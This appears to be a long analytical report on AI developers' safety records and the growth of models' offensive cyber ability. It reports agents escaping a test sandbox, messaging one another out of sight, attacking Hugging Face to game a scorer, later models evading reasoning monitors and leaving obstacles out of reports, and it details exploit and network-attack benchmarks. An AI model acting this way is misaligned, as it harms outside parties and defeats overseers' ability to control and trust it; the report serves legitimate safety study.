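The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades developers on their conduct rather than their spending. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

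| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Some of the low grades may reflect unanswered surveys. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the method does not suit its practice of publishing open-weight models. The objection has some merit, because a company that releases its model weights cannot take some of the measures the experts reward. But a developer's business plan does not make attackers who use its open-weight models any less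 dangerous.

Only a few of the indicators bear directly on misuse, including tests for dangerous abilities, uplift trials, and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Others deal with whistleblowing, watermarks and military contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The institute is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose and what rules they set themselves, but they do not measure how likely an attack is.

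### Promises that depend on competitors

The experts were particularly critical of companies that had withdrawn promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

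According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute also says that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

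There is a serious argument for such conditions. If Anthropic withheld a model that was good at hacking while a rival sold an equally good one, attackers could use the rival's, and Anthropic would have given up revenue without protecting anyone. A company that states such conditions openly may also be more honest than one that leaves in place a pledge it doesn't intend to honour.

A company that promises to pause only if it has a comfortable lead won't have to pause when the race is close, which is when race models predict the least caution. Every company can then use its rivals as a reason to continue. A promise to hold back for as long as rivals do would work better because it gives each rival a reason to join, but companies would need a way to check what the others are doing.

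Calls for a general slowdown have the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of pausing frontier development within a few days of each other in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute objects that each offer applies only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at once on terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause.

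### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a difficult hacking test on several models, mainly an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. It used weaker safeguards than it applies to its products so it could see everything the models could do. The models escaped their isolated test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat on the test.

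OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not improve their scores.

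OpenAI already had some of the precautions that might have prevented this. It monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran the tests without the instructions, control software and filters it applies when customers use its models. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

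Staff had also seen warning signs in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. The people who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked its own agents to it.

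The test gave the agents a reason to look for shortcuts, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely when they cannot make progress.

The evidence about what the agents did is stronger than the evidence about what would have stopped them. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so its claim about a day's warning may overstate what the monitors it had in early July could do. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims about prevention. They spent six days on the premises, covered only the period that OpenAI had set, and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they say that it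 removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they mark. They also admit that they considered whether their wording might discourage developers from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

### What the response cost

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimate the computing power for the investigation cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic was spending that much roughly every one to three hours in the third quarter. Delay and continued monitoring probably cost OpenAI more than the computing power did. OpenAI described the cost as great but did not publish a total. The experts' estimates do not include the losses of Hugging Face and four other services that the models attacked.

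If these estimates are roughly right, OpenAI went without a precaution that would have cost little compared with its other spending. This only partly supports the first premise, because the test lacked safeguards that OpenAI had already built for its public products. The break-in is therefore poor evidence that the company neglected misuse.

### Neglect or an unsolved problem

Many security practitioners regard the break-in as plain negligence. Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that basic, well-known measures, including better isolation and a team of people watching for misbehaviour, would have been enough for models of that level. He said that similar incidents had occurred at Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and AISI within about a year, so the industry had ample warning.

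AISI's presence on that list weakens the explanation based on profit. As a government body, AISI has no customers to win and no rival about to launch a product, yet its agents attacked outsiders too. Inexperience and routine carelessness probably explain part of what happened at the companies as well.

AI as Normal Technology, the project of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agrees with Saxe about the Hugging Face attack but says old security methods will not be enough for more capable agents. It calls for research on AI control, meaning measures outside a model that limit what it can do, and for turning that research into tools ordinary teams can use. Companies would also have to reorganise so that their staff adopt the tools. The essay argues that extra money would do more good if spent on control rather than alignment, which has received most of the attention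 so far.

Saxe agrees with part of this. Researchers want to train models on realistic tasks, which require access to real tools and networks, so they face a trade-off between useful training and safe training. Larger training runs will make the trade-off harder, and he expects today's precautions to be inadequate within a year. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers also doubt that better security controls alone can prevent a repeat as agents improve.

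Events in September and October support both views. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research systems when another model got limited internet access through a configuration error, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power and found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection.

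Some of the weaknesses were previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so no checklist of standard precautions would have included them. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors. METR and Redwood found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Basic discipline would have helped a lot in July, but by October the remaining problems also needed expensive research.

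### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI's behaviour after the attack is the best evidence that developers don't always put capability first. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

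OpenAI also paused because of early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Forlini notes that the company had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing at the Critical level, so in this case it kept a promise even though doing so delayed its work. The promise may have been easier to keep because its researchers already needed the time to repair their systems.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI at first. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. By the end of the month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into outsiders' systems, so it had its own reasons to act and may not have been responding to OpenAI.

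OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days after the September incident. It resumed on 1 October without giving the models internet access, and it intends to keep that restriction until it has adequate safeguards. If Saxe is right about realistic training, the restriction will hinder OpenAI more than a short pause would, because every model trained under it has to learn without the live internet.

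OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision was a commercial sacrifice, but customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It shows that OpenAI will delay a release over unauthorised action, where its interests and the public's overlap, but not that it would delay a model that perfectly obeys all its users, including criminals.

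In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for regulation and a broader industry slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Amodei's request fits the explanation that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give for such appeals, while Altman's reply fits it less well.

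### Pressure from outside and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

Public authorities also began to put pressure on developers. Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in late August over the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft stronger recommendations on AI safety. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that month, with up to 20 years in prison for developers who break it. The recommendations are not binding and the bill is still a proposal, so neither has yet changed the consequences of misuse for developers.

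The EU's power to fine developers and Illinois's audit law can bind unwilling companies, while the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Regulation already seems to affect what companies write down. The Future of Life Institute found that five American developers had published or expanded their safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A regulator that can inspect a company's work is more likely to find out whether the company follows its framework.

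Competition continued in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, nearly two months after it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time. The timing could reflect either a rush to release before Anthropic's debut or simply when engineers finished the repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results than GPT-6 Astra on professional work and prices 20% lower.

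The safety results were more mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found the model had become easier to trick into giving forbidden help, and changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

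In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that check its reasoning. OpenAI had greatly expanded this kind of monitoring after July, so it may now be spending more on a safeguard that catches less. thezvi thinks monitors that cover a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular escape attempts. OpenAI ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol together as its most capable release for cybersecurity tasks, and says it applied its strongest safeguards so far to GPT-6.2 Astra.

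## How fast offensive cyber ability has grown

OpenAI ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as its most capable release for cyber work but did not say how large the differences between its models are. Researchers mainly estimate such differences by working out how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks a model can do, and by having models attempt complete attacks on simulated networks. Both kinds of test show fast growth in ability since late 2024, but the timed tasks are becoming less useful because the best models now solve nearly all of them.

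### Estimating a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. If a model has a horizon of one hour at 50%, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. The model itself may take much less or much more time than the expert.

METR developed the standard method for software tasks. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths and record how long experts take on each one. They then let the model attempt every task and fit a curve to its success rates. The curve is usually a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which treats the step from five minutes to ten as equal to the step from five hours to ten:

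P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes an expert time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^b equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h·4^(−1/b).

For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble AISI's own tasks. If b were 1, the model's 50% horizon would be four times as long, or 64 minutes, and it would have a 20% chance of success at a task that takes an expert about four and a quarter hours. If b were 2, its 50% horizon would be only 32 minutes.

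The more useful success-rate threshold depends on whether failed attempts would be noticed. If an attacker can try five times unnoticed, a model that succeeds half the time will get through at least once in 97% of cases, assuming the attempts are independent. But if one failure would set off an alarm, even an 80% success rate may be too low.

Researchers measure growth by plotting the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. A horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year.

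### How quickly the horizons have doubled

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

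Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
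| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold.

The horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. This 360-fold increase is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every ten months, which supports Lyptus's longer series.

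Lyptus and AISI both found that growth had sped up, and AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software. The horizons are harder to compare, because Lyptus's three hours is a 50% horizon and AISI reports 80% horizons. If b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is 1, a 50% horizon of three hours is equivalent to an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. Doubling times are comparable if b stays about the same from one model to the next. AISI's 2025 estimate of 8 months at both thresholds suggests that b was stable, at least until then.

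AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If all these times were off by the same factor, every horizon would be off by that factor too, but the doubling time would not change.

An error that affects only the longest tasks would change the estimated growth rate, because only recent models can do those tasks. If the estimates of how long they take people are too high, recent models look more capable than they are and growth looks too fast. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them, so its evidence is weakest for the recent models that matter most.

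The trend is also based on a small number of models, though this seems to be a lesser problem. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate for the period before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the trend. But this check cannot detect a fault in the tasks, since every model attempted the same ones.

The tasks are also as narrow as other short challenges. In each, the model must exploit a weakness in one self-contained system, such as a website or a program it must first reverse-engineer. A model could have a long horizon on such tasks and still fail to find its way through a network of fifty machines.

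### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also makes the horizons understate what a model can do with more tokens.

Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. If horizons double every 5.7 months, new models would take about ten months to achieve the same gain at the lower budget, but an attacker who can afford five times as many tokens can get it immediately.

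Even the larger budget is less than most serious attackers would be willing to spend on a valuable target. When AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, so at the same price AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would come to about $6.

A fixed token limit also favors models that use fewer tokens. If a new model solves a problem with 2 million tokens and an older one needs 3 million, only the new model passes under a limit between the two, even though both have the necessary skill. Some of the measured growth is therefore an increase in efficiency, which still matters to attackers because it makes each attempt cheaper.

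However, AISI found that recent models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do. Results measured under a low budget limit therefore probably understate both what a well-funded attacker could achieve and how fast that has grown. AISI kept the limit because without it the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

### Tests that have become too easy

Researchers can estimate a model's time horizon only if it fails some tasks. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them under that limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed it. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI could therefore tell that both models were above its earlier trends, but not by how much.

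If Mythos Preview's horizon is eight hours, it is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes. That is almost five doublings, which would take 23 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI published Mythos Preview's results only eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This rough comparison exaggerates the pace if Sonnet 4.5 was already below the trend, and six tasks are too few to establish a horizon of eight hours. But even a much smaller jump would put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend.

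A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Saturation can hide progress, because two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder problems. It can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

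The model probably scored lower on the newer flaws because they are harder to exploit or because it had learned about the older ones from published discussions during training. Attackers can still use old flaws against companies that are slow to install patches, so the 100% score is relevant to many real victims. The 39% score is a better guide to how the model handles new flaws.

A perfect score may also be impossible. ExploitGym, another test of this kind, contains 898 flaws. According to Epoch AI, the test's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of these allow the full exploit it requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. If noze's figure of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same version of the test, the model reached about two thirds of that maximum.

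In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index to get around the limits of any one test. The index puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

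The index also explains why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Several other tests were too near saturation to separate the models.

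Epoch AI's result is weaker support for the other estimates than a third independent measurement would be, because its index includes AISI's challenges and simulated networks and two tests run by Lyptus. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources, one of which is AISI's networks. Most of the benchmarks concern writing exploits, so the index provides little evidence about phishing or staying hidden.

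The benchmarks also count success differently. Many measure the share of first attempts that succeed, but OpenAI's tests on its own simulated networks count a network as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 10% under the first rule and 81% under the second. Epoch AI's method allows for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, but readers who compare raw percentages can easily attribute a high score to the model's ability when it results from a generous scoring rule.

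### Complete attacks on simulated networks

The designers of AISI's first two cyber ranges planted an attack route in each, and the model started with access to the network. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026).

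No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was among the models that had not finished it. The early version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

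| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not completed | not completed | no result |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | not completed | no result |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed | no result |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no result | no result | failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | no result | no result | 11 of 11 |
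| GPT-6.2 Astra | no result | no result | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 figure for The Last Ones is AISI's from May, while gentic.news reports 2 successes in 10 attempts. A difference of one success matters little with so few attempts, and even the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If both versions were equally good, they would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

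Counts of completed attacks make progress look more sudden than it is, because small gains compound over a chain of steps. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and a model had one try at each, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish the whole attack 30% of the time. Raising that chance to only 98.4% would let it finish 60% of the time.

For an attacker, though, the sudden change is real. An intruder who fails at step 31 may have nothing to sell, while one who completes step 32 controls the network. Counting completed attacks therefore gives a closer measure of harm, although counting completed steps is better for tracking technical progress.

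Irregular's tests of whole attacks show a similar rise. Epoch AI lists success rates on one of Irregular's benchmarks of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. If Irregular's average of 59% for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same scenarios, the best score rose by more than half between June and September 2026.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

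AISI wanted to make its next range harder by strengthening the protections and not planting a route. It built the range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design, according to Help Net Security. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its three parts, used for general office work, managing the computers and research, are administered separately. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack.

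The model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. AISI told it to recover a secret derived from the password of the research network's main administrator account, and gave it no hints. The secret would give the model control of that network's Windows computers.

Unlike the designers of a capture-the-flag task, AISI had tried to build a secure network and did not know of a way through it.

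GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to Mathur. Twelve straight successes are strong evidence of reliability, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still produce such a streak about one time in twenty.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper, with a median run that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% between the two models. If AISI used those prices, the cut would have reduced $429 to about $343. The remaining drop of about half, to $168, must then have come from how the newer model used tokens.

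This fall in cost took less than three months, from the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September to that of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Both models always succeeded, so success rates alone would show no progress between them. Time and cost can still show progress after a test is saturated, and they matter to an attacker who wants to target hundreds of companies at once.

AISI also observed behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. The models may have become better at research, or the earlier ranges, with their planted routes, may have given models less need for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to find a way through the same network favours the first explanation.

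Results outside the simulation also suggest that offensive ability has grown. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and mobile devices, that their makers did not know about. GPT-5.6 Sol had not found them. Exploiting a flaw in one product is not a complete attack on a company, but these products were not deliberately made vulnerable for a test.

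CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI says progress in 2026 was faster than it forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, came out five months after the first model to finish The Last Ones. The failed forecasts are useful evidence because AISI made them before it knew the results and had no obvious reason to set them too low. But AISI based its prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy on the network's intended design, and a mistake made the actual network easier.

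The comparison with April has other gaps. AISI hasn't published results for any one model on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so the two tests have no common scale. All three models in the Zero Energy test came from OpenAI, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later. The best models can clearly do much more than they could in April, but these results don't support a new doubling time.

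### Whether the results are a floor

AISI says readers should treat its estimate as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. One reason is that a test cannot show the limit of a model's ability if the model always passes it. AISI also says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, Help Net Security reports. It thinks the new research behaviour is a sign of abilities that the test did not fully draw out.

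Several features of the test made the task easier, however:

- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.
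- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms.

The result is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do under these conditions, but not on how they would do against the network AISI intended, because nobody knows how many runs would have failed at the outward-facing machines. The router error did not work entirely in the models' favour, though, because they had to find and exploit a mistake that AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC had all missed. Real networks contain many such mistakes.

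The success rates also do not apply to an ordinary customer who asks the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company, because the models' own safeguards were off during testing.

Live networks differ from the simulation in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own computers, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security. Real companies also have old equipment and forgotten accounts, which make an intruder's work easier. But a good security team may notice an intruder within minutes, and it would have had more than five hours to react even in GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

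The most important missing measurement is therefore how well models avoid detection. Irregular's results suggest that this skill has improved much less than others. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on some groups of tasks but scored 52% on evasion, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also made no successful attack on Irregular's fully hardened targets, though Irregular's standard for "hardened" was evidently stricter than the one in Zero Energy. If evasion continues to lag, the horizons and the range results will overstate the danger to well-defended organisations, but not to the many where nobody monitors for attacks.

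There is a little evidence from ranges with an active defender. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the set-up, when the company's automated defender closed off connections and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics develops such tools and has an interest in the result, but even by its figures, a test without defenders can be misleading for some networks and fairly accurate for others.

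Haigh's judgement for the NCSC is more cautious than AISI's reference to a floor. He says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Nobody has measured that share, but the NCSC deals with real incidents and knows how poorly many organisations protect themselves.

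AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strictly in the next version of Zero Energy. According to Mathur, it will also start some runs outside the network and others inside, to measure separately how well a model breaks in and what it does once it has access.

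## Whether hacking skill is a by-product of general capability

Models may have become better at hacking because developers trained them to hack, or because they improved generally at coding, reasoning and planning. Developers could easily leave the skill out only in the first case.

The strong form of the by-product claim is that general training alone produces offensive skill, so a model would become a capable hacker even if its developer never trained it on a security task. The weak form is that general skill is necessary and accounts for most of a model's hacking ability, while security training and a good scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working loop) supply the rest.

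### How programming skills carry over to attacks

A programmer who checks a colleague's code looks for places where it does something its author did not intend. Someone looking for vulnerabilities does the same but also asks whether an outsider could trigger the mistake on purpose. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw came from two mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in code the system would not normally reach. A reader had to follow the arithmetic through both to see that together they could crash the machine.

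Recognising flaws may not require the best models. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it in a large program, so small models might not have found these flaws unaided.

Turning a flaw into an exploit takes more reasoning. The flaw may let an attacker overwrite only a few bytes of memory. The attacker must then work out what depends on those bytes and how to get past the program's other protections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

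*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which the model wrote a reliable exploit for a known browser flaw. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the ExploitBench test, had discussed the same plan with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says that nothing about the technique was public, so the model probably worked it out rather than remembering it.

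An attack on a whole network also takes planning and memory. The model has to keep track of the machines it has found, the attempts that failed and the goal it is working towards. A software engineer needs much the same ability when changing a program that spans hundreds of files.

Tool use lets a model check its guesses. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and repeated this until it had a result to report. A coding assistant follows the same loop when it fixes code that fails a test. Anthropic ran these searches in Claude Code, its ordinary programming tool.

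### Why success is easy to check

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result by running tests. Much of hacking is equally easy to check, since success can mean that the target crashes, the model retrieves a hidden flag, or it gains a permission it should not have. Carlini and colleagues relied on AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all were real.

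Testers can also score partial progress. ExploitBench splits exploit writing into 16 abilities and checks each automatically. For the harder ones, it repeats the check with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model cannot pass by memorising one address.

Clear signals of success make the by-product claim more plausible, because a model that has learned from programming tasks to guess, test and correct can do the same when it attacks software. They also make the rival explanation more plausible, because a developer with an automatic scorer can train a model directly on hacking almost as easily as on coding.

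Some kinds of hacking have no such signal. If a customer of an online shop can open another customer's order, the shop has a serious flaw, but nothing crashes, so the model has to know who was supposed to see the order. Staying hidden is probably even harder to learn, because an intruder seldom finds out which action raised the alarm. If clear signals drive progress, models should improve more slowly at these skills. GPT-6 Astra's tiny gain on Irregular's evasion tests fits that prediction.

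### What Anthropic found with Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

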